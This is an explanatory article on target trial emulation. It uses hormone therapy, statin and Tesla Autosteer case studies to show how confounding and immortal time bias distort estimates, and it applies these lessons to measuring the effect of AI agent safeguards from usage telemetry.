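# Target trial emulation and the effects of AI agent safeguards

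## Hormone therapy and the idea of a target trial

Target trial emulation is a method from epidemiology for estimating the effect of a treatment from existing records. The researcher writes down the protocol of the randomized trial that would answer the question (the target trial) and then imitates each part of it with the records. *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* (Hernán and Robins, 2016) describes causal analysis of large databases as an attempt to imitate the target trial when nobody can run it.

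Companies that deploy AI agents may be in that situation. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands or sending messages. A safeguard is a mechanism meant to stop or limit harmful agent actions, such as an approval prompt or an automatic check. The companies keep telemetry, which is a record of how their product is used, including actions, settings, approvals, blocks and errors. A session is one continuous piece of work by a user with an agent. Suppose the telemetry shows less harm in sessions with a safeguard on. The safeguard may have prevented the harm, or careful users may be the ones who switch it on, and their sessions would have gone well anyway. A company could distinguish between these explanations with a randomized holdout, a randomly chosen group left without a feature so that its effect can be measured. But withholding protection at random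 is hard to justify when the feature is there to stop an agent from deleting someone's files, and without a holdout the company has to rely on its telemetry.

### Confounding, with invented numbers

In epidemiology, confounding is a difference between the groups, other than the treatment, that also affects the outcome. In a hypothetical set of 2,000 sessions, experts run half and novices run the other half. Harm occurs in 1% of the experts' sessions and 4% of the novices'. Experts switch the safeguard on in 80% of their sessions and novices in 20% of theirs, but it has no effect on harm.

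| Users | Sessions with safeguard | Harmful | Sessions without | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 800 | 8 | 200 | 2 |
| Novices | 200 | 8 | 800 | 32 |
| All | 1,000 | 16 (1.6%) | 1,000 | 34 (3.4%) |

The harm rate is 1% for experts and 4% for novices, with or without the safeguard. In the bottom row, the rate is less than half as high with the safeguard (1.6 / 3.4 = 0.47) only because the group with it is mostly experts and the group without it is mostly novices.

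Standardization gives both groups the same mix of users. The analyst takes the risk in each row and averages the rows in the proportions of the whole population, here half and half:

- with the safeguard: 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 4% = 2.5%
- without it: 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 4% = 2.5%

In symbols, the standardized risk under treatment a is Σ P(L = l) × P(harm | A = a, L = l), where A is the treatment, L is the confounder (here, experience), and the sum is over all values l of L.

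Inverse probability weighting gives the same figure by changing how much each session counts. Each session's weight is one divided by the probability of the treatment it had, given the user's experience. For an expert session with the safeguard on, that probability is 0.8 and the weight is 1.25. For an expert session without it, the probability is 0.2 and the weight is 5, so the session represents itself and four expert sessions that had the safeguard on. The weights are reversed for novices. With the safeguard on, the 8 harmful expert sessions count as 10 and the 8 harmful novice sessions as 40, which makes 50 in a weighted total of 2,000, or 2.5%. Without it, the 2 harmful expert sessions count as 10 and the 32 harmful novice sessions as 40, which is again 2.5%. In the weighted population, experience no longer predicts who uses the safeguard. Randomization would have done this, on average,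 for every trait.

Standardization and weighting give the same answer when there is a single yes-or-no confounder. With dozens of confounders, the analyst needs a statistical model, and that model can be wrong. Standardization requires a model of the outcome, and weighting requires a model of the choice of treatment. Neither method helps if the telemetry doesn't record experience. The analyst then has only the bottom row of the table, and a million more sessions would make the estimate of 0.47 more precise without removing the confounding.

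### Hormones and heart disease

In a famous medical case, records and a trial led to opposite conclusions. In the 1980s and 1990s, several cohort studies, which follow people for years without assigning them treatment, suggested that women who took hormones after menopause had less coronary heart disease. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* (Suissa, 2012) cites a 1998 meta-analysis with pooled relative risks of 0.66 and 0.70, or roughly a third fewer events among hormone users.

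One of the largest of these cohorts was the Nurses' Health Study. It began in 1976, when 121,700 nurses aged 30 to 55 filled in a mailed questionnaire, and the researchers sent them a new one every two years. In *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention* (2000), Grodstein, Manson and colleagues followed 70,533 postmenopausal women for up to 20 years and counted 1,258 major coronary events (nonfatal heart attacks and coronary deaths). Current users of hormones had 0.61 times the risk of women who had never used them (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.71).

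The study was careful and adjusted for the obvious confounders. With adjustment for age alone, the relative risk was 0.54. Adding other risk factors such as smoking, weight, blood pressure and cholesterol raised it to 0.61, largely because current users were leaner and smoked less. Adding diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise raised it only to 0.64. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the remaining confounding was too small to explain a reduction of more than a third.

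The Women's Health Initiative, an American research program, then tested hormone therapy in a randomized trial, recruiting at 40 clinical centers between 1993 and 1998. Its investigators randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 who still had a uterus to daily estrogen plus progestin or to a placebo, according to *Menopausal hormone therapy and primary liver cancer*, a later analysis of the same women. They stopped the trial early, after a little over five years, because of an increased risk of breast cancer, according to *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials*. They had found no protection for the heart. Suissa gives the 2002 hazard ratio for coronary disease as 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63). A hazard ratio is the rate of events in one group divided by the rate in the other, among people who have not yet had an event. In the final count, the rate was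 24% higher with hormones than with placebo. A companion trial of estrogen alone, in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy, showed neither benefit nor harm to the heart.

The first possible explanation is unmeasured confounding, since women who choose hormones may be healthier in ways the studies did not record. The stroke results count against this. Grodstein and colleagues had found more strokes among women on estrogen plus progestin (relative risk 1.45), as the trial investigators did later, and a healthier way of life should have lowered that risk too. But the Women's Health Initiative also ran an observational study of 53,054 women alongside the trial. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* reports hazard ratios from that study that were 39 to 48% lower than the trial's, for stroke and blood clots as well as for heart disease. Better general health would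 lower all three, so there was probably some confounding.

In that observational study, though, a third of the women were already taking the combined hormones when it began, which raises the other possible explanation. Grodstein and colleagues likewise compared women who were on hormones with women who had never taken them, and 85% of the current users' follow-up time came from women who had used hormones for two or more years. Epidemiologists use the term "prevalent users" for people who started a treatment before follow-up began. To be included as a prevalent user, a woman must have started the hormones and then neither had a heart attack nor stopped taking them before that point.

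In another invented example, a thousand women start a drug and a thousand similar women do not. In each group 100 are frail, and only the frail have heart attacks, at a rate of 20% a year. The drug triples that rate to 60% in the first year and has no effect afterwards. In year one there are 60 heart attacks among the users and 20 among the non-users. That leaves 940 users, of whom 40 are frail, and 980 non-users, of whom 80 are frail. In year two the frail have the same 20% rate in both groups, so there are 8 heart attacks among the 940 users (0.85%) and 16 among the 980 non-users (1.63%). An analyst who starts counting in year two would conclude that the drug roughly halves the risk. Over both years, however, the users had 68 heart attacks and the non-users 36. The analyst's error is not due to confounding, because the two groups were identical on the first day.

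The nurses' questionnaires could hide early harm in one more way. Grodstein and colleagues classified each woman's hormone use for two years at a time, based on what she reported at the start of each period. A woman who returned her form in January, began hormones in March and had a heart attack in October would be counted as a never-user who had a heart attack. They warned that they could observe little of the first months of use. Their relative risk of 0.40 for women with less than a year of use was based on nine events, all in women who were taking hormones and free of heart disease when they filled out a questionnaire.

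### The same records, analyzed as a sequence of trials

Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, reanalyzed the Nurses' Health Study, imitating the design of the Women's Health Initiative trial. Grodstein, Manson and Willett, who had all co-authored the 2000 paper, were also co-authors of this one. The new analysis grouped women by whether they started hormones, while the old one had grouped them by whether they were taking hormones. The team treated the study as a sequence of trials. For each trial, they took the women who were eligible at its start, divided them into those who began estrogen plus progestin and those who did not, and followed both groups from that point.

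A woman who did not start hormone therapy could be eligible again for the next trial in the sequence. *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* (Hernán, Sauer and colleagues, 2016) describes a woman who meets the criteria from age 52 to 62 and so has 120 eligible months. The analyst may use the first month, a random month, or all of them if the statistical analysis accounts for the same woman appearing many times.

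The 2008 results, as hazard ratios for coronary heart disease with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Started versus did not start | Adjusted for adherence |
|---|---|---|
| First two years | 1.42 (0.92–2.20) | 1.61 (0.97–2.66) |
| Entire follow-up | 0.96 (0.78–1.18) | 0.98 (0.66–1.49) |
| Women within 10 years of menopause | 0.84 (0.61–1.14) | 0.54 (0.19–1.51) |
| Women further from menopause | 1.12 (0.84–1.48) | 1.20 (0.78–1.84) |

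The apparent protection disappears in data from the same study that had suggested it. Hernán and colleagues describe the estimates in the first column as similar to the trial's, but the similarity is loose. Every interval in the table includes 1, so these records do not establish early harm on their own. The team also knew by 2008 what the trial had found, and analysts who know the answer have many chances to arrive at it, even when acting in good faith. A stricter test is to apply one method to many trials, as a later project did when it used insurance records to emulate thirty-two drug trials.

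Researchers, including some of those who wrote the 2008 paper, still disagree about how much of the old error came from long-standing users. In that paper, Hernán and colleagues concluded that differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the discrepancy. Hernán goes further on his Harvard web page, where he writes that prevalent-user bias "played a key role in the debacle". He says the paper is milder because its co-authors negotiated the wording for several years. By his account, one withdrew their name after the journal had accepted the paper, and some of the others published separate commentaries on it, a few of them quite critical. In 2017 Bhupathiraju, Grodstein and colleagues still considered age, time since menopause and the formulation of the hormones as possible explanations. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a 2026 review,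 also sets out the "timing hypothesis" that younger women may respond differently, since most women in the trial started long after menopause, when their risk was already high.

These explanations overlap. If the harm comes early, a five-year trial gives it a lot of weight, a cohort followed for longer from the start of treatment dilutes it, and a comparison made up mostly of women several years into treatment mostly misses it. The move from 0.61 to 0.96 also can't be attributed to one change, because the reanalysis began follow-up when treatment started, kept women in their group after they stopped treatment, and covered only the combined hormones, for which the 2000 paper had a relative risk of 0.64. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology*, a 2024 primer, likewise describes the mismatch between the cohort analyses and any possible trial as one commonly cited reason for the discrepancy.

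Long-standing users are the wrong group for studying the effect of starting treatment, but they can be used to study the effect of stopping it. Hernán and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that current users can enter a target trial that compares stopping with continuing, which is also the decision they face.

### The protocol, part by part

Much of the confusion over hormones came from analyses that never said which trial they stood in for. The TARGET guideline of 2025 is meant to make researchers say it. Its developers, Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, had found that published emulations often left out key parts of the protocol. They surveyed 18 experts from six countries, held a three-day meeting in June 2024 and tried out drafts on 108 people. The result is a checklist of 21 items. At its core are two parallel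 lists, one for the trial the researcher would have liked to run and one for how the data stand in for each part of it. For hormones and heart disease the lists look roughly like this:

| Part of the protocol | The trial | The imitation in cohort records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Postmenopausal women aged 50–79 with a uterus and no earlier breast cancer | The same, as far as the questionnaires allow, and not already on hormones |
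| Strategies | Daily estrogen plus progestin at a fixed dose, or placebo | Starting estrogen plus progestin, or not starting |
| Assignment | Random | By what each woman did at time zero |
| Follow-up | From randomization to event, death or end of study | From time zero to the same end points |
| Outcome | Coronary heart disease | Heart attacks and coronary deaths, with medical records as a check |
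| Causal contrast | Effect of assignment; effect of adherence | Starters against non-starters; the same with adjustment for adherence |
| Identifying assumptions | Few for the effect of assignment, if nobody drops out | No unmeasured confounding, positivity, well-defined treatment |
| Analysis | Comparison of the groups as randomized | The same comparison after adjustment for confounders |

Time zero is when a person meets the eligibility criteria, is assigned a strategy and starts follow-up. In a real trial these happen together, because a woman cannot be randomized before she qualifies and the trial staff count follow-up from the day of randomization. In a database they can happen at different times. An analyst can start follow-up a year after treatment began, and so include prevalent users. An analyst can also group people by what they did after follow-up began, which creates immortal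 time, a period of follow-up when members of one group could not have had the outcome.

The strategies row involves a compromise, because records contain no placebo and both the nurses and their doctors knew who was taking hormones. Cashin and colleagues therefore define the target as a pragmatic trial whose participants may know what they are taking. This makes the target of the 2008 analysis a little different from the blinded trial that people compare it with. Cashin and colleagues also advise against the phrase "emulated trial", because readers may take such a study for a randomized one.

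Sometimes a patient's data fit more than one strategy at time zero. Hernán and colleagues (2016) give the example of starting an anemia drug if hemoglobin falls below 10 g/dL versus never starting it. Every patient's hemoglobin is above 10 at time zero, so everyone's data fit both strategies. The analyst can copy each patient's record, assign one copy to each strategy, and end a copy's follow-up when the patient deviates from its assigned strategy. A similar problem arises when only five people start a drug on the day they qualify but 5,000 start within three months. A target trial with a three-month grace period for starting the drug can use all 5,000.

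### The effect of assignment and the effect of adherence

The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of being assigned to a strategy, whether or not the person follows it. The per-protocol effect is the effect of following the assigned strategy throughout. A Swedish emulation from 2024, *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease*, estimated both from prescription records. The intention-to-treat analysis ignored treatment changes after the first day, so a woman who never collected a second prescription still counted as a starter, and a woman who began hormones two years later still counted as a non-starter. In the per-protocol analysis, the researchers censored a woman's data, meaning they ended her follow-up, when she stopped treatment, changed preparation or, in the comparison group, started hormones.

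The two effects can differ greatly. If most people stop taking a drug within weeks, its intention-to-treat effect may be close to zero even when the drug is powerful. For a safeguard, the intention-to-treat effect would be the effect of starting a session with it on, even if the user turns it off after ten minutes. The per-protocol effect would be the effect of leaving it on until the session ends. A company choosing a default setting probably wants the intention-to-treat effect, while an engineer who wonders whether the safeguard catches anything wants the per-protocol effect.

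Censoring brings back the problem of selection. Suppose women tend to stop hormones when they develop chest pain. The women who remain are then healthier, on average, than the group that started. To correct for this, the analyst estimates at each step the probability that a woman with a given history would continue, and weights those who did continue by the inverse of that probability. If half the women with chest pain stop, each one who continues counts twice, and the weights multiply over successive steps. Adjusting for chest pain in an ordinary regression could remove part of the effect under study, because the hormones may themselves cause chest pain. Hernán and colleagues used this weighting in 2008 for the right-hand column of their results, where the early hazard ratio rises from 1.42 to 1.61.

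Real trials have the same difficulty. Women in the Women's Health Initiative trial also stopped taking their pills. Toh, Hernández-Díaz and colleagues reanalyzed the trial in *Coronary heart disease in postmenopausal recipients of estrogen plus progestin therapy* to estimate the effect of continuous therapy. Treatment was randomized only at the start, and each woman then decided whether to continue, so a per-protocol estimate must adjust for measured confounders even in a randomized trial.

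### What the analyst has to assume

No unmeasured confounding means that, among people with the same recorded variables L, the treatment A a person chose is independent of the outcome Yᵃ they would have under treatment a. This is written Yᵃ ⊥ A | L. The invented table met this condition by construction. The condition would fail if the experts who switched the safeguard on had done so because they were about to work on something dangerous, and the standardized figures would then make the safeguard look worse than it is. No test on the same data can confirm the assumption, so researchers can only argue for it from what they know about why people choose their treatments.

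Positivity is the condition that every kind of subject has some chance of receiving each strategy, or P(A = a | L = l) > 0 for every l that occurs. If all 1,000 expert sessions in the invented example had run with the safeguard on, there would be no expert sessions without it for comparison, and the weight for such a session would be one divided by zero. Unlike confounding, a violation of positivity is often visible in the data. The usual remedy is to narrow the question. A target trial of hormones should use its eligibility criteria to exclude women whose doctors would never prescribe them hormones. In the invented example, the analyst could estimate the safeguard's effect only for novices.

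The treatment must also be defined well enough that any remaining variation in what counts as "with" or "without" it does not matter for the outcome. Hernán and some of his colleagues argue that "what is the effect of obesity on mortality?" is a poor causal question for this reason. A person can lose weight by dieting, exercising or falling ill, and there is no reason to expect these to affect survival equally. Cashin and colleagues therefore ask for strategies described in enough detail that someone could carry them out, including dose, duration and the permitted reasons for stopping. "Uses a safeguard" is too vague if it covers both a user who reads each approval prompt and one who clicks through them all.

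### Which errors the method removes

Cashin and colleagues say the framework, correctly followed, should eliminate some biases that come from misusing the data, namely those caused by adding people to the analysis after their treatment has begun and by errors that generate immortal time. Hernán, Sauer and colleagues call these self-inflicted injuries. Researchers can correct them by rearranging the data they already have, as they did with the nurses' questionnaires, where the apparent protection then disappeared.

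Emulating a target trial does not remove confounding, measurement error or missing data, because those are limits of the records. Even a good protocol can't recover a start date that nobody wrote down. In the hormone case, the women reported their treatment every two years, which is coarse for a question about harm in the first months. An emulation with a flawless time zero can still be badly wrong if the people who chose the treatment differed from the others in some unrecorded way, and its careful layout may make the wrong answer more persuasive.

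Researchers can at least check for unmeasured confounding, and Cashin and colleagues ask them to report any such checks. One check is a negative control, a comparison in which the true effect is known to be zero. If women on hormones also had fewer fatal accidents as car passengers, they would differ from other women in something besides hormones. Another is quantitative bias analysis, in which the analyst calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to produce the result. In the bottom row of the invented table, where experience is unrecorded, the apparent risk ratio is 0.47. If an unseen trait multiplied the risk of harm by four and was present in 20% of the sessions with the safeguard and 80% of those without, it would produce a ratio of (0.2 × 4 + 0.8) / (0.8 × 4 + 0.2) = 1.6 / 3.4, or 0.47, even if the safeguard had no effect. The calculation doesn't show whether such a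 trait exists, so the analyst would need other information about the users to find out.

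## Statins and Autosteer: false benefits from miscounted time

Even without confounding, an analysis can make a useless treatment appear to have a large benefit if the analyst uses events after time zero to decide who counts as treated. In their 2016 paper, Hernán and colleagues imagine a study of aspirin and death after colon cancer surgery in which patients count as aspirin users if they fill at least three prescriptions. Suppose filling three takes a year. Anyone who dies sooner never counts as a user, so the users' first year is immortal time, in which their risk of death is zero by definition.

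Some invented numbers show the size of the error. A thousand patients start aspirin after surgery and a thousand similar patients do not. Aspirin has no effect, and in both groups 10% of those alive at the start of a year die on its last day. After two years each group has had 190 deaths in 1,900 person-years (one person-year is one person followed for one year), a rate of 10 per 100. The analyst then regroups the patients by prescriptions filled:

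1. Of the 1,000 starters, 900 live to fill a third prescription and become the aspirin group.
2. The other 100 died before they could fill it, so the analyst moves them and their deaths to the no-aspirin group.
3. The aspirin group now has 90 deaths in 1,800 person-years, or 5 per 100. Half of those person-years come from the year in which nobody in the group could die.
4. The no-aspirin group has 290 deaths in 2,000 person-years, or 14.5 per 100.

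The rate ratio is 0.34, so aspirin appears to prevent two deaths in three. Two obvious corrections don't remove the bias. If the analyst drops the 100 early deaths, the rates are 5 and 10 per 100, and aspirin still appears to halve mortality. If the analyst instead starts counting the aspirin group's time at the third prescription, the immortal year is excluded and the group's rate returns to 10, but the other group still includes the early deaths and the ratio is 0.69. This second correction resembles an error called excluded immortal time bias. *Evaluation of Time-related Bias With Non-user Control* describes that error as less well known than the usual immortal time bias but probably common.

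A randomized trial avoids this problem because a patient assigned to aspirin stays in the aspirin group even if she dies before collecting any. A study of AI agents would have the same problem as the aspirin study if it counted a whole session as protected when the user switched a safeguard on halfway through.

### Immortal time and selection

In the aspirin example, the analyst begins follow-up on the right day but assigns patients to groups too late. The main timing error in the hormone studies was instead to begin follow-up after many women had already started treatment, when the women still available to study were a selected group.

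The two errors also mislead under different conditions. Suppose the aspirin analyst groups patients correctly but starts counting in year two. Each group then has 90 deaths among 900 people, and the comparison is fair because a drug with no effect has not changed who survived the first year. A late start misleads when the treatment removes vulnerable people early, or when people who feel ill stop taking it and so drop out of the "current users". Immortal time makes a treatment look good even when neither of these happens and the treatment has no effect.

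Eligibility rules can cause bias in the same way. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study that compared replacing one knee with replacing both in stages. The study included only patients who supplied follow-up data 12 months after surgery. If people in lasting pain are less likely to reply, and the reply rate differs between the operations, this rule biases the comparison before any analysis begins. The paper also cites a survey by Yaacoub and colleagues of 200 observational drug studies, more than 75% of which had at least one avoidable bias from a misaligned time zero.

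### Statins and cancer

Statins are drugs that lower cholesterol. Many observational studies suggested that they also reduce the risk of cancer, sometimes by an implausible amount. In a 2007 study of US veterans, Khurana, Bejjanki and Caldito compared people who had taken statins for more than four years with people who had not taken them. The odds ratio for lung cancer was 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.26). Because lung cancer is uncommon, this means the statin users were roughly three-quarters less likely to have it. But when Emberson and the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration (2012) pooled data on 175,000 people from 27 randomized trials, they found no effect of lowering cholesterol on cancer.

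Hansford and colleagues identify both timing errors in the earlier analyses. Those analyses grouped people by how long they eventually took statins, which creates immortal time because a person who developed cancer in the second year could not reach four cancer-free years on the drug. They also included people who were already taking statins when follow-up began.

In *Avoidable flaws in observational analyses*, Dickerman, García-Albéniz and colleagues (2019) specified a target trial of starting a statin versus not starting one. They emulated it with the electronic health records of 733,804 UK adults, of whom 28,408 developed cancer over ten years of follow-up. Cancer-free survival at ten years was 0.5 percentage points lower among those who started a statin (95% confidence interval from 1.0 lower to no difference). The per-protocol estimate was 0.3 points lower (from 1.5 lower to 0.5 higher).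 The hazard ratio was 1.02 (0.99 to 1.05), so the apparent protection disappeared.

The team then analyzed the same records as earlier researchers had, and statins again appeared strongly protective. *Innovative trial approaches in immune-mediated inflammatory diseases* describes the flawed comparison as between people with several years of statin therapy and people without it. Adjusting for potential confounders did not remove the bias, because people who died early could not have accumulated several years of therapy.

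The second result is more informative than the first. A near-null estimate could come from two biases that cancel, and the team already knew what the trials had found. But changing the design made the large benefit reappear in the same records, which is good evidence that the design was enough to produce it.

But correct timing does not guarantee agreement with trials. *Association between statin use and risk of incident cancer*, published in January 2026, is also a target trial emulation of starting a statin versus not starting. Among 12,557 older adults, the 1,596 who started had 16.0 cancers per 1,000 person-years and the others had 21.6, with an adjusted hazard ratio of 0.70 (0.59 to 0.82). Given the 27 trials, unmeasured differences between the groups or a mistake in the emulation seem more likely explanations than an effect of statins in healthy older people that did not occur in the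 trials.

### A series of trials

Dickerman and colleagues avoided both timing errors by using a series of trials, as the hormone team had done, with a new trial beginning every month. A man who qualifies for a statin in January and starts one in June enters the January through May trials as a non-starter and the June trial as a starter, after which he is no longer eligible. At each entry, the analyst classifies him using only what is in the records by that date, so later events can't change his group.

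If he develops cancer in October, an intention-to-treat analysis counts it once among the starters, in the June trial, and five times among the non-starters, in the five earlier trials. Similarly, if a man in a real trial was assigned to no statin but took one anyway, his cancer would count in the no-statin group.

The spacing of the trials also matters. *Effects of statins and aspirin on HCC risk in alcohol-related cirrhosis*, a study of liver cancer, used 20 trials that started six months apart and ran for five years each. It counted patients as exposed if they had begun the drug in the six months before a trial's start date and were still taking it on that date. A patient who began a statin in February and died in April would therefore not enter the July trial as a statin user. Some selection remains, but far less than in a study of people who have taken the drug for years.

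A series of trials can also estimate a slightly different effect from a single trial. Wiener, Latour and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing causal estimands from sequential nested versus single point target trials*, simulated 5,000 cohorts of 5,000 people with a liver disease that could only get worse. In some scenarios, the drug halved the two-year risk for patients with mild disease but cut it by only 10% for those with severe disease. In a single trial at the first visit, 25% of patients had severe disease. The series also included the second visit, when more patients had severe disease, and in one version they made up 70% of the treated entries. Even after adjustment for confounding, the drug looked less effective in the series than in the single trial.

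Both answers are correct for the patients they describe. When Wiener and colleagues reweighted the series to match the severity of patients at the first visit, the discrepancy disappeared, but the series lost most of the extra precision that is the usual reason for running one. In the scenarios where the drug reduced everyone's risk by the same proportion, adjusting for confounding was enough.

### Cloning, censoring and weighting

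A series of trials works when a person's treatment on the first day shows which strategy the person is following, but often it doesn't. Hansford and colleagues discuss a comparison of elderly lung cancer patients who have surgery within six months of diagnosis with those who have no surgery. Few patients have surgery on the day of diagnosis, so on that day almost everyone's records fit both strategies. An analyst who assigns patients to groups by looking ahead to see who had surgery gives the surgery group up to six months of immortal time and puts every patient who died while waiting in the no-surgery group.

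The remedy is cloning, which means copying each patient's record as in the anemia example. An invented patient, diagnosed on 1 January, has surgery on 15 April and dies in September of the following year. The analyst handles her record as follows:

- On 1 January one copy enters the surgery group and the other enters the no-surgery group. Follow-up starts for both.
- On 15 April the no-surgery copy departs from its strategy. The analyst censors it, and it contributes three and a half months of survival and no death.
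- The surgery copy continues, and contributes a death after about 20 months.

If she had died in February while waiting for the operation, her death would have counted once in each group. Cloning removes immortal time because an early death no longer counts only against the group without surgery. If she had lived and never had surgery, the analyst would have censored the surgery copy on 1 July and kept following the no-surgery copy.

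Censoring causes selection here too, because surgeons prefer to operate on fitter patients, who then leave the no-surgery group. The analyst again compensates with inverse probability weights. Suppose five patients of the same age, cancer stage and general health are alive without surgery at the start of April, and one of them has surgery that month. The no-surgery copies of the other four then each count 1.25 times, so that together they represent all five. If one in ten similar patients has surgery in May, the weight of each remaining copy is divided by 0.9 and rises to about 1.39.

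The analyst must weight the surgery group at the end of the six months. If ten similar patients reach June without surgery and two have it in June, the analyst censors the surgery copies of the other eight and counts each of the remaining two five times. Copies of patients who had surgery earlier keep a weight of one at this step because those patients had already done what their strategy required. None of these weights can correct for a reason missing from the records, such as a surgeon's impression of how a patient walked into the room.

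Hernán and colleagues point out that an analyst who uses cloning can't estimate an intention-to-treat effect, only the effect of following each strategy. Both groups begin with the same people, so without censoring they would have identical outcomes. A simpler design avoids clones by comparing surgery at diagnosis with no surgery at diagnosis, but few patients have surgery that quickly, and doctors may have little interest in the answer.

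The choice of method changed the conclusion in several cancer studies. Hansford and colleagues describe one in which Boyne and colleagues compared shorter and longer chemotherapy for colon cancer. When they grouped patients by how much chemotherapy they received, shorter treatment seemed to more than triple the death rate (hazard ratio 3.33, 95% confidence interval 1.04 to 10.65). A patient who dies early has necessarily had a short course, so this grouping made short courses look dangerous. With cloning, censoring and weighting, the hazard ratio was 0.96 (0.43 to 2.14). A randomized trial had also found 0.96, with a much narrower interval (0.85 to 1.08).

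*Estimates of Overall Survival in Patients With Cancer Receiving Different Treatment Regimens* reports similar tests of two drugs that had shown no survival benefit in trials. Without cloning, erlotinib appeared to reduce mortality by about a third (0.68, 0.54 to 0.87). With cloning, the estimate was consistent with the trial's null result. For fluorouracil, the analysis without cloning may have erred in the other direction, with a ratio of 1.14 (0.95 to 1.36) compared with 0.95 (0.85 to 1.04) from the emulation. Researchers therefore can't assume that timing mistakes always make a treatment look better than it is.

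### Tesla's Autosteer

A related error appeared in a finding by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In January 2017 the agency published the results of its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, opened after a fatal crash in Florida. It found no defect that required a recall, and it said that the crash rate of Tesla's cars had "dropped by almost 40 percent" after the installation of Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers the car. Fortune (2017) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, repeated the sentence on Twitter the same day.

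According to Electrek, NHTSA reported 1.3 crashes with airbag deployment per million miles before Autosteer was installed and 0.8 after. These rates covered all driving, whether or not the driver was using Autopilot, so the claim was about having Autosteer installed, much as an intention-to-treat effect is about being assigned a treatment. NHTSA did not publish the crash counts and mileage used to calculate the rates.

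Quality Control Systems, a Maryland research company, requested the data in February 2017 under the Freedom of Information Act and sued in June because it had received no decision. In July NHTSA notified the company that it had denied the request, saying that disclosure would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". The government released the data in November 2018, after a court opinion against NHTSA. The company published its reanalysis in February 2019 as *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*.

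NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed. Tesla appears to have supplied two odometer readings instead, the last before installation and the first after it. For many cars the two readings were far apart, or one or both were missing. NHTSA left the miles between the readings out of its calculation. When the earlier reading was missing, it counted the car's crashes before installation but none of its miles. The table gives the counts from the reanalysis, with miles in millions and rates per million miles.

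| Odometer readings | Cars | Crashes before | Miles before | Rate before | Crashes after | Miles after | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and identical | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 0.76 | 64 | 52.8 | 1.21 |
| Both, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 1.59 | 45 | 63.2 | 0.71 |
| Only the one after | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | – | 46 | 78.4 | 0.59 |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | – | 32 | 41.5 | 0.77 |
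| All cars | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 1.33 | 192 | 235.9 | 0.81 |

The last row, which includes 135 cars with other gaps in their records, reproduces NHTSA's claim of a 39% fall, from 1.33 to 0.81. But 18 of the 86 earlier crashes involved cars with no earlier miles recorded. Removing those crashes lowers the earlier rate to 1.05 and the fall to 22%. In the only group with complete mileage, the rate rose by 59%.

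For the cars with a gap between readings, the crash rate could have risen or fallen after Autosteer was installed, depending on when the missing miles were driven. Quality Control Systems put the gap at about 59 million miles, 2.6 times the miles counted before installation. The crash rate rose from 0.44 to 0.71 if the cars drove all of those miles before they had Autosteer, and fell from 1.59 to 0.37 if they drove all of them afterwards. The gap was concentrated among cars with very few recorded miles before installation, which suggests that many of the missing miles were driven before installation, but the data do not show how many.

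The aspirin analyst counted time when no death could occur, while NHTSA counted crashes but left out the miles the cars had driven before them. In both cases the events and the time at risk came from different periods, so a rate calculated from them is meaningless.

### The response and the limits of the reanalysis

NHTSA told reporters that it was reviewing the report "with interest" and would comment as appropriate (Insurance Journal, 2019). By May 2018, before it released the data, the agency was already calling its own assessment "cursory". Quality Control Systems says neither the investigator nor the reviewer of the original work answered its invitations to discuss the findings.

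The reanalysis is much stronger as a criticism of the 40% figure than as evidence that Autosteer causes crashes. The 5,714 cars are 13% of the total and not a random sample, and their rates are based on 32 and 64 crashes. Bishop (2019), in *NHTSA claim concerning safety correlation of Tesla SW*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, put the margins of error at 0.13 and 0.15, which makes the difference between the rates a little over twice its standard error. Bishop also adjusted the figures for all cars by estimating the missing miles. He concluded that, if his analysis was correct, Autosteer made "little or no difference" (quoted in Morgan, 2019), whereas earlier analyses of the same spreadsheet had found a large benefit and a large harm.

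Quality Control Systems itself acknowledged several problems. In its statistical model of the 5,714 cars, Autosteer multiplied the odds of an airbag deployment by 2.4 (1.57 to 3.8), but the model also implied that cars driven further were less likely to crash. The company suggested that a crash reduces a car's mileage by taking it off the road, or that the data were too inaccurate to trust.

These data also contain a form of immortal time. NHTSA asked Tesla only about cars that had Autopilot, and many of these received it through a software update after they were already on the road. A car destroyed in a crash before the update could not be in the data. The recorded crashes before installation are therefore mostly ones that did not destroy the car, and 83 of the 86 cars involved later drove with Autosteer. This makes the earlier rate too low and could account for some of the 59% rise. Another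 bias works in the opposite direction. Tesla had enabled automatic emergency braking and collision warnings before Autosteer, but some of the earlier miles were driven without these features, which would make the later period look safer even if Autosteer had no effect.

Quality Control Systems cites insurance records from the Highway Loss Data Institute, which found 13% fewer collision claims for the Tesla Model S with Autopilot enabled, but no statistically significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

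Quality Control Systems notes that Tesla had sold the same models in the same years without Autopilot, and that these cars would have been a natural comparison group. An analyst could have done a better study by comparing, each month, cars that had just received Autosteer with similar cars that lacked it, and counting miles and crashes for both from the same day. NHTSA would have had to request data on the cars without Autopilot and the mileage at which each airbag deployed, because the data it used contained neither.

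## Thirty-two drug trials repeated with insurance records

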